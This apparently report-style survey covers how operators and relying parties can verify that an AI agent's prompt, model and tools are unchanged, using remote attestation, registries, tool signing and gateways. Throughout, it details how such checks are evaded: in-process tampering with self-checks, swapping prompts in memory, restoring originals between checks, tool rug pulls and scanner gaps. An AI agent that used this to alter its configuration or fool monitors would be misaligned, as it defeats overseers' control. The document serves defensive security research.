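Checking at every call leaves the least time for a change to go unnoticed, but it requires the most work. According to the draft, issuing an intent token adds only about 4.3% overhead compared with a standard OAuth token. The larger burden is that every call would need its own request to the authorization server. The 2025 paper acknowledges that one-time tokens would increase the number of requests. The prototype can avoid this by storing tokens for reuse, which saves time by skipping the check.

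Kaptein and colleagues propose a different kind of check at every step. A policy engine outside the agent would estimate the probability that each proposed action breaks a rule, given the actions the agent has already taken. If an agent had read confidential data, for example, the engine could block an external email that would otherwise be acceptable. The engine doesn't need a checksum, and it could stop a harmful action whether the cause was an altered prompt or a mistake by the model. It wouldn't detect an altered prompt that led only to permitted actions. It would also miss any action that bypassed it, such as an email sent by a program the agent had written for itself. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments.

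### When the operator changes its own agent

The operator may also change the agent. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists insiders and developers as a separate class of adversary because they have direct access to prompts, settings and secrets. Under Agentic JWT, an operator with registration rights can register a new prompt at any time, and the authorization server will accept it from then on. GitHub would then receive tokens with a different checksum. It could detect the change only if it had kept the old checksum, and comparing the two would not show what had changed.

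Developers on Ethereum, a public blockchain, have proposed a way to give outsiders notice. Their proposal, *ERC-8004*, defines a public registry of agents. Each entry has a number and the address of a registration file, which describes the agent and lists its endpoints, the network addresses where others can reach it. The agent's owner can change the file's address or let someone else do so. Clients can publish ratings of agents from 0 to 100, which other clients may use to choose one.

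The ratings describe past work, which may have come from a different configuration. *The Shape-Shifting Agent* (Antoine, 2026), an article on the blog of the blockchain explorer Ethernal, describes a hypothetical agent that has earned a high score by auditing code. Its owner switches it to a cheaper, less capable model. The score stays the same, and the client learns of the change only after an audit misses a serious bug.

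ERC-8172 is a proposed extension to the registry that would delay such changes. In *ERC-8172*, the proposer's own announcement, Cyberpaisa writes that once an agent has passed verification, "nothing stops it from instantly swapping its endpoint or configuration". With the extension, an owner would submit a new file address and the registry would announce it publicly. The new address would take effect only after a waiting period, during which the owner could cancel the change and clients could examine it or stop using the agent. In one of Antoine's examples, 300 blocks of the waiting period remain, or about an hour on Ethereum's main network.

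Antoine's claim that the existing registry sends no standard notification when an agent's data changes is wrong, at least for data stored on the blockchain. ERC-8004 requires a public event whenever someone sets such data, and QuickNode (2026), a company that documents the registry, describes another event for the file's address. Clients can therefore already learn of these changes after they happen, and the extension would add advance notice.

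An operator trying to hide a change could easily avoid the delay. The extension is optional and, according to Antoine, sets no minimum waiting period, so a registry could set it to zero. It also applies only to the address of the registration file. If that is an ordinary web address, the owner can replace the file there without changing the address or recording anything on the blockchain. Owners can prevent this by storing the file on IPFS, a network where a file's address depends on its content, so a changed file gets a new address. But the agent runs on a server behind the endpoints listed in the file, and the operator can change the prompt on that server without touching the file.

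Antoine suggests that clients compare an agent's registry data at the start of each job with the data they originally verified. This would reveal an announced change but not a new prompt on the operator's server. Ethereum's standard states that the registry cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless. For that it relies on ratings, independent validation and evidence from trusted execution environments (TEEs). In March 2026, Antoine reported that the proposal for the delay was still waiting for a final reviewer. The delay would mainly help honest operators give their clients time to prepare for a change.

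### Why a program cannot vouch for itself

The weakness in the library's self-check is not specific to Agentic JWT. The patcher's process already has the registered checksum, the application's credential and the agent's private key, which are all it needs to send a convincing report. An intruder who changes the process can keep them and make the altered program send exactly the messages that the original would have sent, so the server could not tell the two programs apart by examining the messages.

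The server could send a new random number with each check and ask for a hash of that number together with the configuration. This would stop an intruder from repeating an old answer. But if the intruder has kept a copy of the registered configuration, the altered program can compute the right answer from the copy while the agent follows a different prompt.

Software developers faced the same problem long before AI agents, when they tried to stop users from removing copy protection. Chang and Atallah (2001), in *Protecting Software Code by Guards*, proposed distributing many small checks, called guards, throughout a program. Each guard hashes part of the code, and guards can also protect one another, which makes tampering harder because an attacker cannot simply remove one. Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji (2005) then showed, in *A Generic Attack on Checksumming-Based Software Tamper Resistance*,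 that an attacker could alter the program while leaving every guard in place. They modified the operating system so that the processor executed an altered copy of the code while the guards read and hashed the original, so the checks still passed.

That attack required control of the operating system. Doing the same to an agent can be easier, because a prompt is ordinary data. Code inside the process could leave the registered prompt where the library looks for it and send the model a different one. Kaptein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about guardrails, the safety checks developers build into an agent. They argue that nobody can enforce these checks independently of the agent, and that an agent that can write code could in principle bypass them.

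Some researchers have tried to get reliable answers from software by timing it. In *Pioneer* (2005), Seshadri and colleagues had an outside computer send a random number to the machine under test and measure how long the machine took to return a checksum. They designed the calculation so that tampering would slow it down. The method depends on knowing the machine's exact processor and on preventing a faster computer from helping it. Both conditions are hard to meet for an agent that runs on rented cloud hardware and routinely communicates with other computers.

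A more practical form of outside help is a separate program that the agent cannot change. An operator could send all of the agent's requests through a gateway that runs under a different account or on another machine and hashes the system prompt and tool definitions in each request before passing it to the model. The hashes would cover the text that the model actually receives, and an intruder in the agent's process could not falsify them. The agent must have no other way to reach the model, and the hashes would still not cover the code that runs when the model calls a tool. This arrangement could protect an operator from intruders, but it would not be enough for GitHub, because the operator controls the gateway. GitHub would need evidence from something that the operator cannot alter, such as a signature made by the machine's hardware.

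## What remote attestation proves and on what assumptions

In remote attestation, a protected part of the machine, such as a security chip, signs a statement of what the machine is running. The signing key never leaves the protected part, so an operator who controls all the ordinary software cannot forge the signature. But the statement covers only what was measured, and most attestation systems measure a program when it loads. If someone later changes the prompt in memory, those measurements stay the same.

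### One exchange

Two documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, describe how the parties communicate. RFC 9334, an informational document by Birkholz and colleagues, sets out the roles but leaves message formats to other documents. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a token format and was published in April 2025 as RFC 9711, a proposed standard.

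RFC 9334 divides the attester into two parts. The target environment is the software whose state matters to the verifier, and the attesting environment measures it and signs the results. The RFC assumes the two are isolated enough that the target cannot forge evidence about itself. Agentic JWT does not meet this assumption on an ordinary machine, because its shim library measures the process it runs in.

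Suppose GitHub accepted merges from the patcher only after attestation. One exchange would go like this:

1. The verifier sends the patcher's machine a nonce, which is an unpredictable random number.
2. The attesting environment collects measurements of the operating system, the agent's program and, if the designer has provided for it, the prompt.
3. Protected hardware signs the measurements together with the nonce.
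4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with its reference values.
5. GitHub receives the verifier's result and decides whether to accept the merge.

The result can reach GitHub in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the patcher's machine receives the result and presents it to GitHub, much as it would present an access token. In the background-check model, the machine gives its evidence to GitHub, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result. The passport model lets the machine reuse a result, which saves work but lengthens the gap between check and use.

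A simplified evidence token for the patcher might contain these fields:

```
eat_nonce:     (the verifier's random number)
iat:           (creation time)
uptime:        259200
dbgstat:       disabled-since-boot
measurements:  (hashes of the software and the prompt)
```

The uptime is the number of seconds since the machine started, here three days. The debug status, dbgstat, has five levels, from "enabled" to "disabled-fully-and-permanently". Under plain "disabled", someone could still have used a debugger the day before, which "disabled-since-boot" rules out. The field covers debugging hardware and privileged tools that can inspect or change the whole system. It does not clearly cover an ordinary debugger that one program attaches to another under the same user account.

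The standard (Lundblade et al.) makes all of these fields optional, so a valid token can omit the debug status or the measurements. It also sets no minimum level of security, and some implementations protect the signing key only with software. A well-formed token therefore doesn't prove that hardware signed it. The verifier has to recognise the key, usually because the manufacturer has vouched for it in what RFC 9334 calls an endorsement.

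The verifier can report one of four outcomes for each measurement: success, failure, not run or absent. If GitHub rejected only failures, it would accept an agent whose prompt nobody had measured.

The verifier also needs to know that the evidence describes the machine that is connecting to GitHub. Otherwise the operator could keep the registered agent on one machine to respond to the verifier while an altered agent on another machine did the merging. In *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004) suggest linking the certificate for the signing key to the certificate that identifies the machine on the encrypted connection. For the patcher, the attested software could generate the agent's private key itself and include the matching public key in the evidence. GitHub would then accept only requests signed with the private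 key.

### Freshness

The nonce stops a compromised machine from reusing evidence it produced before the compromise. If the machine could guess the nonce, it could collect signatures in advance, so RFC 9711 requires nonces to have at least 64 bits of randomness.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to nonces. An attester with a trustworthy clock can sign a timestamp, but many trusted execution environments (TEEs) have no clock of their own and cannot trust one outside the TEE. Alternatively, a server can periodically send a new identifier to both the attester and the verifier, and the attester includes the latest one in its evidence. Many machines can share the same identifier, so the verifier does not have to track a separate nonce for each.

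A nonce shows when the hardware signed the evidence, which may be long after it took the measurements. Suppose the patcher's machine measures the prompt at start-up on Monday and someone changes the prompt in memory on Wednesday. On Thursday the verifier sends a new nonce and receives a validly signed token that is seconds old but contains Monday's measurement. Lundblade and colleagues write that some data in a token may be days old, and their examples include measurements from start-up. A separate timestamp can show how old a measurement is, but not what has changed since.

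Even a new measurement can be out of date by the time GitHub acts on it. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the attester might change immediately after producing its evidence. They write that the aim is to shorten the delay to one the verifier or relying party will accept.

### How a chip records a sequence

The system that Sailer and colleagues built for Linux uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that is now common in PCs. The chip holds signing keys and a small set of registers for measurements. A running machine loads hundreds of files, far more than the chip has registers, so software combines many measurements in one register by "extending" it:

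new = H(old || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || joins the two values end to end. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. Only a restart resets it to zero.

A toy version with small numbers shows why order and omissions matter. The machine multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits, instead of hashing. It loads a Python interpreter with measurement 12, then the agent's program with measurement 45, then a prompt with measurement 7.

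| What the machine measures | Register after each step |
|---|---|
| Interpreter, program, prompt | 12, 81, **50** |
| Program, interpreter, prompt | 45, 47, **48** |
| Interpreter, prompt (program omitted) | 12, **43** |

A verifier that expects 50 will detect both the wrong order and the missing program. Because this arithmetic is so simple, an attacker could bring the register to 50 by extending 43 with 21. With a secure hash function, finding such a value is computationally infeasible. Sailer and colleagues used SHA-1, an older function for which researchers have since found pairs of inputs with the same hash. Current TPMs also support SHA-256.

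The verifier cannot tell from the final value which files contributed to it, so the machine also sends the full list of measurements in order. The verifier repeats the calculation from the list and compares the result with the signed register value. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps the list in ordinary memory. An intruder with root access could delete an entry there, but the list would then no longer produce the value in the register.

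This requires software to extend the register before the measured file can have any effect. Each stage of the start-up process therefore measures the next before handing over control. The firmware measures the program that loads the operating system, that program measures the kernel, and the kernel measures the applications. Nothing measures the first stage, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's word for it. Birkholz and colleagues call such components roots of trust.

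In a test, Sailer and colleagues attacked their own machine with a rootkit, a set of tools that hides an intruder's presence. The rootkit replaced the machine's logging program, and the replacement appeared on the list with a different hash. The lists were short enough to check in full, with about 250 entries on a typical web server and no more than 500 on an author's workstation. Linux has included a version of this system since 2009.

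A restart erases both the list of measurements and the register. If the verifier checked the patcher's machine before and after a merge, an intruder could take over after the first check, carry out the merge and restart the machine before the second. Sailer and colleagues propose using a counter in the TPM that goes up at every restart and never goes down. If the kernel includes the counter in the list of measurements, the verifier can detect a restart between the checks by requiring that the later list begin with the whole of the earlier one.

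### What load-time measurements leave out

A matching measurement list shows which files the machine loaded, but the programs may have changed since then. *Dynamic integrity measurement and attestation* (Davi, Sadeghi and Winandy, 2009) notes that such measurements establish integrity at load time and do not detect attacks on a running program.

Sailer and colleagues explicitly assume that measuring a program's code is enough to describe its behaviour, including any ability to change itself. That is reasonable for a logging program, but an agent's behaviour depends far more on its prompt and model than on its code. The same code could run an agent that patches software carefully or one that patches it recklessly.

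The basic system would not measure all of the patcher's code. The kernel recognises programs and libraries because the system maps them into memory as executable, but an interpreter reads scripts as ordinary files. For an agent written in Python, the kernel would measure the interpreter but not the agent's code or prompt. Sailer and colleagues modified bash, a common Linux command interpreter, to request a measurement of each script before running it, and expected other interpreters to need similar changes. An agent's program could request a measurement of its prompt file in the same way.

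The verifier would then have to trust the program to measure the file it actually uses. For example, the Apache web server's usual configuration file may have the expected contents while a command-line option makes the server load a different file.

Some data has no reference value. A configuration file has approved contents, but nobody can say in advance which orders a bookshop's database should contain. Sailer and colleagues conclude that measuring such data is useless because the verifier cannot predict the acceptable values. An agent's registered prompt has a reference value, but its stored notes and the manifests it reads do not, so measuring them could not show whether someone had planted instructions in them.

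Sailer's system does detect some later changes. If a process tries to access the kernel's memory through a special file, or to open a script for writing while another program is using it, the kernel extends the register with a random number and then discards the number. After that, no list can match the register, and the machine fails every attestation until it restarts. But a Python assignment or a call to process_vm_writev could change the patcher's prompt without opening a file, so the register would stay the same.

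### Attesting a program while it runs

Dynamic attestation checks properties that should hold throughout a program's execution. Some concern its structure, such as a function returning to the place that called it. Others concern its data, such as a variable staying within a certain range. For a fixed prompt, the property would be that the prompt's hash always equals the registered one. The checker would need to know which copy of the prompt the program sends to the model, and it would need protection from that program. It could also miss a change that someone reversed before the next check.

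Control-flow attestation records the path that a program takes through its own code. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, built such a system for small embedded devices. They divide the program into blocks of instructions, each of which ends where execution can jump elsewhere. As the program moves from block to block, isolated software updates a hash:

new hash = H(old hash, block number)

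C-FLAT builds its hash the same way as the TPM register, with blocks of code in place of files. The verifier computes the hashes of all legitimate paths beforehand and checks whether the hash it receives is among them. Because every number of loop repetitions would otherwise produce a different hash, C-FLAT hashes each path through a loop separately and reports how many times the program took it.

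Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on the control software of a syringe pump, a device that dispenses small amounts of fluid. The program had 13,000 instructions, and they wrote three attacks on it:

- One chained together pieces of the program's own code to start the pump without a request. The path produced an unknown hash.
- Another changed the variable that holds the amount of fluid. The path was legitimate, but the loop count revealed how much the pump had dispensed.
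- The last altered the table that matches electrical signals to keys, so the program responded as though someone had pressed a key. The loop count showed which key, and a verifier who knew that nobody had pressed it could recognise the attack.

Attestation added 1.2 seconds to a dose of 0.5 millilitres, which such a pump might take an hour to deliver.

The attacks on the fluid variable and the key table changed only data. C-FLAT could detect them because that data determined how often a loop ran. It cannot detect a data change that leaves the execution path the same, and Abera and colleagues exclude such attacks from their scope. In their example, a program reads data from memory and sends it over a network. If an attacker redirects the read to a private key, the program sends the key by executing the same instructions.

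Altering a prompt has much the same effect. The patcher's program runs the same loop of requests and tool calls whatever the prompt says. If an intruder deletes the instruction to verify changes, and the model then requests a merge without checking the package, the program takes a different but legitimate path, because the loop lets the model call its tools in any order. A model with the registered prompt might occasionally skip the check too. A shorter prompt might also make a copying loop run fewer times, but manifests vary in length as well, so the verifier would have no correct count to compare against.

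Python adds another difficulty because C-FLAT follows machine code, which for a Python agent is the interpreter's code. The interpreter reads the agent's program as data, so an intruder could replace the function that checks for known flaws while the interpreter stayed on legitimate paths. Abera and colleagues also say that C-FLAT is not meant for arbitrarily complex applications. Their larger test program had 70,000 instructions, and a Python interpreter has many more. A verifier could instead examine the agent's actions, such as the files it opens, as Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Attestation is All You Need*.

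### Changes that come and go between checks

An intruder who restores the original before every check will pass all of them. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, describe what it would take to rule this out as a game between a verifier and an attacker:

1. The verifier chooses a starting time, t₀.
2. The attacker gets full control of the device's software.
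3. At a later time, t₁, the attacker receives a new challenge, which serves as the nonce.
4. The attacker wins by producing evidence that the verifier accepts, even though the device's program memory differed from the approved contents at some moment between t₀ and t₁.

An attestation system is secure against changes to a device's code if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of making them undetected. Ordinary attestation doesn't meet this standard, because an attacker can modify the code, run it, and restore the original before the device responds to an attestation request.

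Measuring often enough to catch malware that erases itself can take up most of a device's processing time. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues consider malware that needs a million processor cycles to infect a device, do its work and erase itself. On the type of chip they used, measuring 4 kilobytes of program memory takes 3.6 million cycles. To be sure of catching the malware, the device would have to start each measurement less than a million cycles after finishing the last one. That would leave less than 22% of its time (1 million of every 4.6 million cycles) for its job.

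RATA uses a small hardware component that monitors program memory and records the time of every write in a location that no software can change. Every attestation includes this time, so the verifier can detect that the code was changed even if an intruder has since restored the original. A version for devices without a trustworthy clock instead stores the verifier's challenge from the first authenticated check after a write. If the device still holds the challenge from last week's check, nothing has written to its program memory since then.

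The researchers proved that both versions meet their definition of security, provided nobody tampers with the hardware. RATA can also make attestation faster, because a device whose code has not changed needs to attest only the record of the last write. According to *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024), this takes about 50 milliseconds on a chip with 8 kilobytes of program memory, compared with 1 second for measuring the code.

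RATA would not detect a change to the patcher's prompt, however. It monitors only program memory, and its definition of security excludes data memory because these devices cannot execute code from it. That limit is sensible for ordinary malware, but a prompt affects what an agent does without being executable code. Hardware could in principle monitor a prompt the same way if the program kept it at a fixed address and built every request from that copy. RATA is for microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, not the servers that agents usually run on.

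### What a trusted execution environment adds

A TEE prevents some changes outright. The hardware measures the TEE's initial contents when it starts. From then on, outsiders cannot write to the agent's memory or attach a debugger, as long as the TEE's debug mode is off. Only software inside the TEE can change what the hardware measured, so the start-up measurement remains informative for longer than it would on an ordinary machine.

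Some TEEs contain a single process, while others contain a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. In a virtual machine, another process could still attach a debugger to the patcher if that operating system allowed it. An operator who could log in to the virtual machine as an administrator would regain the access that the hardware blocks from outside.

The hardware does not restrict what the code inside does with its own memory, so any package that the patcher loads could still replace the prompt, as in the toy example. The replacement is an ordinary write to the program's own memory. Prompt injection also still works, since the agent still has to read outside material.

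Many agents load their prompt after start-up, from a file or a remote store outside the TEE. The start-up measurement then covers the code that fetches the prompt but not the prompt itself. The operator can fix this by building the prompt into the TEE's initial contents, so that any edit changes the measurement, or by building in only the approved prompt's hash and having the program refuse any prompt that doesn't match. If the prompt has to change while the agent runs, and the TEE has registers that software can extend, the program can record each new version there before using it.

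These solutions rely on the code inside the TEE working as intended, and someone has to read that code to check that it does. A matching measurement shows only that the TEE started with the same code that person read.

If GitHub wants protection from the operator, it can't rely on a reference value that the operator registered. The operator could write a program that accepts a new prompt over the network at any time, register that program's measurement and pass every attestation without falsifying anything. To rule that out, GitHub would need a reference value from an independent reviewer who had read the source code and confirmed that it produced the measured program. If the agent used a hosted model, GitHub would also need separate evidence about the model.

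### Comparing the guarantees

All five approaches depend on hardware that works as its makers specify, a signing key that stays secret and a verifier with suitable reference values. They also assume that nobody physically attacks the hardware. The table applies each approach to the patcher and lists what else the verifier must trust.

| Type of attestation | Changes it detects | Changes it prevents | Changes it misses | What else the verifier must trust |
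|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load-time measurement (Sailer and colleagues) | Edits to program files, and to the prompt file if the program requests its measurement, once the machine loads them | None | Process-memory writing, debugger attachment and reflection after loading | The firmware, the kernel and every program that requests measurements |
| Dynamic properties | Violations of a stated property that are present during a check | None | Changes that violate no stated property, or that someone reverses before the check | The checker, its isolation from the agent and the choice of properties |
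| Control-flow attestation (Abera and colleagues) | Changes that cause an unknown path or an unexpected loop count | None | A new prompt or other altered data that leaves the path legitimate | The isolated measurement software, a separate measurement of the program's code and the verifier's list of legitimate paths |
| Time of last write (De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues) | Any write to program memory since a chosen time, even if someone has reversed it | None | Changes to data, including the prompt | The monitoring component and the measurement code in read-only memory |
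| TEE with start-up measurement | Changes to the initial contents, including a built-in prompt, before the TEE starts | Process-memory writing and debugger attachment from outside | Reflection and other changes by code inside; edits to a prompt stored outside, unless the program checks the text; changes on tool servers | The TEE's firmware and all the code inside it |

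## Experiments with software that rechecks an agent's configuration

Several groups have built software that compares an agent, or part of one, with an approved version after registration. An operator could run the four systems below without special hardware, but none of them can rule out interference by the operator.

Among the developers of these systems, only Nguyen and Husain, of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, have published tests in which they changed an agent's model, tools and system prompt. They report the results in their November 2026 paper, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. ATI's identifiers depend only on an agent's key, so a separate check has to detect edits to the prompt.

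### The ATI experiment

ATI consists of five groups of checks, which Nguyen and Husain call planes:

- Identity checks that the agent has signed its request with its own key.
- Trust checks that a recognised organisation has issued a valid certificate for that key.
- Attestation compares the agent's model, one of its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved values.
- Policy applies three rules to database reads and writes. One of them forbids an agent to change another organisation's records.
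- Accountability keeps a signed log and blocks nothing.

Nguyen and Husain built a simulation of eight organisations, each with five agents that do the work of university offices such as admissions and financial aid. They used two of the organisations for the attack tests and wrote 14 attacks, three of which change an agent's configuration. The first runs the registrar's agent on a different model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The second uses a poisoned version of the web-search tool that returns false content and an instruction to leak data. The third adds a hidden instruction to the agent's system prompt.

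Each attack was run on five models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), with five wordings and three repeats, for 75 trials per attack. Five judge models read each trial and decided by majority whether the defences or the model had stopped the attack. The judges were unanimous in 86% of trials. Four of them were also among the models under test, so they sometimes graded their own transcripts.

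The researchers began with no defences, then added one plane at a time. The table shows the share of trials in which the attack failed. An asterisk marks a figure that Nguyen and Husain inferred from how the checks work rather than from trials.

| Attack | No defence | Identity added | Trust added | Attestation added | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
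| Replacing the web-search tool | 79% | 77% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Tampering with the system prompt | 27% | 27%* | 27%* | 100% | 100%* |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 53% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Average of all 14 attacks | 43% | 49% | 61% | 76% | 84% |

Without attestation, an attack failed only if the model refused. No model stopped the replacement attack, because GPT-3.5-Turbo did the registrar's job and there was nothing suspicious to refuse. The poisoned tool's request was more obviously harmful, and the models usually refused it. With attestation on, the program compared the configuration with the approved one before calling the model, so stopping an attack no longer depended on the model's refusal.

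Attestation made no difference to prompt injection, where the hidden instruction was in notes that the advising agent read rather than in its configuration. The attack never failed on two of the models, but it failed 93% of the time on another.

The three configuration attacks account for almost all of the rise in the average from 61% to 76%. The average is a poor measure of the danger to a real agent, because it gives equal weight to 14 attacks that the researchers chose. It would have been lower with more kinds of prompt injection and higher with more kinds of forged certificate. For the 11 attacks that Nguyen and Husain ran at every stage, the average rose from 40% to 80%.

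The defences did not hinder ordinary work. The agents completed 91% of harmless tasks without ATI and 92% with it, in 90 trials per condition.

All the checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, or roughly 0.02% of a model call that lasts one second. Verifying signatures and certificates took 151 of those microseconds. The attestation check took 0.2 microseconds, excluding the time to hash the system prompt. Hashing a prompt of a few pages should add only microseconds, so frequent checks should cause little delay. Nguyen and Husain did not measure performance with thousands of agents or under heavy load.

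### What the ATI tests did not try

The attacker in these tests changed the agent but not the check, so the 100% figures show that the comparison worked when nobody interfered with it. ATI's monitor runs outside the language model but inside the same Python process as the agent, and the approved values are there too. Code in that process could replace the comparison or the stored hash, which is also the weakness of the library in Agentic JWT. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the check can catch changes by ordinary software but can't guarantee integrity against someone who controls the machine.

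The check runs once, when a request enters the federation, and covers only the first agent the request reaches. If that agent passes the work to an agent in another office, nothing checks the second agent's prompt. Nothing rechecks the first agent before the task ends.

The tool check is weaker than the prompt check because it compares only the names of the function and its module (the file of code that contains it), without hashing anything. It caught the poisoned web-search tool, but it would accept altered code under the same two names.

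Some of the figures in the table are also less certain than they look. The figures for attacks that none of the checks addressed still changed by 10 to 25 percentage points between stages, which Nguyen and Husain treat as noise. In the early stages, three of the five models sometimes returned an empty reply. The judges may have counted these replies as refusals, so the 79% for tool tampering may be too high. The figures for prompt tampering without a defence come from 67 trials, because the researchers left out those that failed with a software error.

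The models are also old. Most date from 2024, and an operator in late 2026 would probably use a much more capable one. A newer model might refuse a tampered prompt more than 27% of the time, or follow it more competently. Either change would make little difference to the results with attestation on, because the program rejects the request before the model runs.

Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package, but they did not run these experiments on it. In the simulation, an organisation checks its own agent before that agent answers a request. The package instead lets the organisation that receives a request check the agent that sent it. The sender's organisation writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Each request must include a signed report of what the agent is running now, and a proxy, a program in front of the receiving agent, compares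 the report with the token. According to Nguyen and Husain, who examined the public code of several similar tools in October 2026, no other tool let a second organisation check an agent in this way.

GitHub could run such a proxy and learn that the patcher's prompt no longer matched the one the operator had approved. But the report comes from the patcher's own machine, so an intruder who controlled that machine could keep reporting the old hash. The Entity Attestation Token format that the package uses does not prevent this. GitHub would also depend on the operator for the approved values.

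### Tools that change after approval

An agent's tools often belong to someone else, who can change them at any time. In a "rug pull", the provider of a tool, or an intruder on the provider's server, waits until the user has approved the tool and then changes what it does. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a tool that sets a new desktop wallpaper every day. The user lets it access the internet and change the wallpaper. Weeks later, the provider alters the tool so that it also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads the matching files. The tool keeps its name and version number, and the user isn't asked to approve it again.

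MCP, the common interface for agents' tools, does not prevent this. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, lists the rug pull as number 16. According to the paper, MCP has no mandatory cryptographic way to identify a server or verify the integrity of what it provides.

ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, would add signatures and version numbers to tool definitions. The provider signs the whole definition, including the tool's name, description, parameters and permissions, and has to issue a new version whenever any of these change. The client, the part of the user's application that connects to tool servers, keeps the version number and hash of each definition that the user has approved. When it receives a definition, it proceeds as follows:

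1. It verifies the provider's signature and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. If the version is the approved one, it compares the hashes. If they differ, it logs possible tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again.
3. If the version is newer, it asks the user to approve it.
4. If the version is older, it logs a warning. The designers leave it to each application whether to allow the tool.

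The sample code accepts an older version after the warning, without asking the user. An attacker could exploit this by offering an old version with a known flaw, which would still have a valid signature.

Signatures work well against an impostor who does not have the provider's key, but a dishonest provider can sign a harmful version with its own key. The defence against a rug pull is therefore the user's decision to approve or reject that version. Tools that update often would produce frequent requests, and people may start to approve them without reading, a problem that Shen and colleagues include in their catalogue as "consent fatigue".

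The provider might also change only the code on its server and leave the definition as it was, as in the wallpaper example. To address this, Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the answers it returns. But the wallpaper tool could copy files in the background while still accepting the same requests and returning the same answers, so the contract's hash would not change. Strict limits on what the tool may access could still stop the copying, if the user's application enforces them.

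The proposal has had little testing. Bhatt and colleagues link to a modified version of MCP's Python software to show that the design is feasible. They don't report attacking it, measuring its speed or trying it with users.

### How Microsoft's toolkit compares hashes

Microsoft (2026) released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April. The toolkit puts a gateway between an agent and its tool servers, partly to detect rug pulls. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, defines a fingerprint for each tool, containing SHA-256 hashes of the tool's description and of its schema, which lists the parameters. The software must report a critical threat if either hash has changed.

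The specification requires this fingerprint comparison when a tool registers again or during a periodic scan, but it does not say how often to scan. Before each call, the gateway checks lists of blocked and allowed tools, asks for human approval if the tool requires it, and applies a limit on the number of calls. It does not compare fingerprints then, so an agent could keep using a changed tool until the next scan. The default limit in the specification is 100 calls in five minutes, so with hourly scans an agent could make about 1,200 calls to a changed tool before the gateway detected the change.

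The source code of Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.3.0*, a preview version of the toolkit in the programming language Rust, shows three more ways to miss a change:

- The function that registers a tool replaces the stored hashes if the tool has changed, and it does so without an alert. If an operator's program registered every incoming definition and only then scanned it, the scan would compare the new definition with itself.
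- The scanner holds the fingerprints in memory, so a restart erases them. Unless the operator's program registers saved copies of the approved definitions, it will have nothing to compare the next definition with.
- A tool without a stored fingerprint produces no rug-pull alert. Because the scanner looks up fingerprints by the names of the server and the tool, a renamed tool counts as new.

An operator can avoid the first two problems by saving the approved definitions and scanning before registering. The operator's program also has to act on the result, because the scanner only lists threats and does not block the tool.

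The draft specification contains a second comparison, called schema drift detection. It rates every change to a tool's description as "info", its lowest level, while the fingerprint check rates the same change as critical. An agent's model reads the description to decide when and how to use the tool, so a new description can change what the agent does. The low rating would make sense for ordinary software, where a description is documentation for programmers.

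Microsoft's Rust code includes an automated test for rug pulls. The test registers a tool with the description "Search the web", adds a few words about fetching secrets, and confirms that the scanner reports a threat. This checks that the function works, but it does not attack a running agent. Nguyen and Husain note that Microsoft had published detection rates for the toolkit's prompt-injection detector, but not how often attacks get past the toolkit's enforcement.

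Where the software runs also matters. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced a package for .NET, its programming platform, that developers add to their own MCP servers. It scans tools at start-up and applies rules to tool calls. The package could help an honest provider find a mistake or an intruder's change, but a provider planning a rug pull could leave it out. Protection from such a provider requires a gateway on the agent's side.

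### Checking code as it loads

Sharma, Wittlinger and colleagues (2024) built *SBOM.EXE*, a system that checks the code of Java programs rather than definitions. They tested it on ordinary applications, with no AI agents, but one of the attacks exploited the Log4j flaw, which Goswami uses as the precedent for T4.

A Java program consists of classes, which are units of code that Java loads as it needs them. It can download a class or generate one while the program is running. The Log4j attack exploited this by making the program load a class from the attacker's server. SBOM.EXE prevents such attacks with a list of approved classes and their hashes. (An SBOM, or software bill of materials, is an inventory of the components in a program.) The developer builds the list before the program goes into use, from three sources:

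- the standard library that comes with Java
- the program itself and the packages that it depends on
- classes that appear only at run time, which SBOM.EXE collects by running the program's tests

The list contained 25,381 classes for the small program that the researchers used to reproduce the Log4j attack. All but 1,296 came from the standard library, and only 27 appeared at run time.

When the program starts, SBOM.EXE attaches a monitor to it. The monitor hashes each class that Java is about to load and shuts the program down if the hash is not on the list. Sharma and colleagues reproduced the Log4j attack and similar attacks on the H2 database and Apache Commons Configuration, a package that reads settings files. Each time, the monitor stopped the program before the attacker's class could run.

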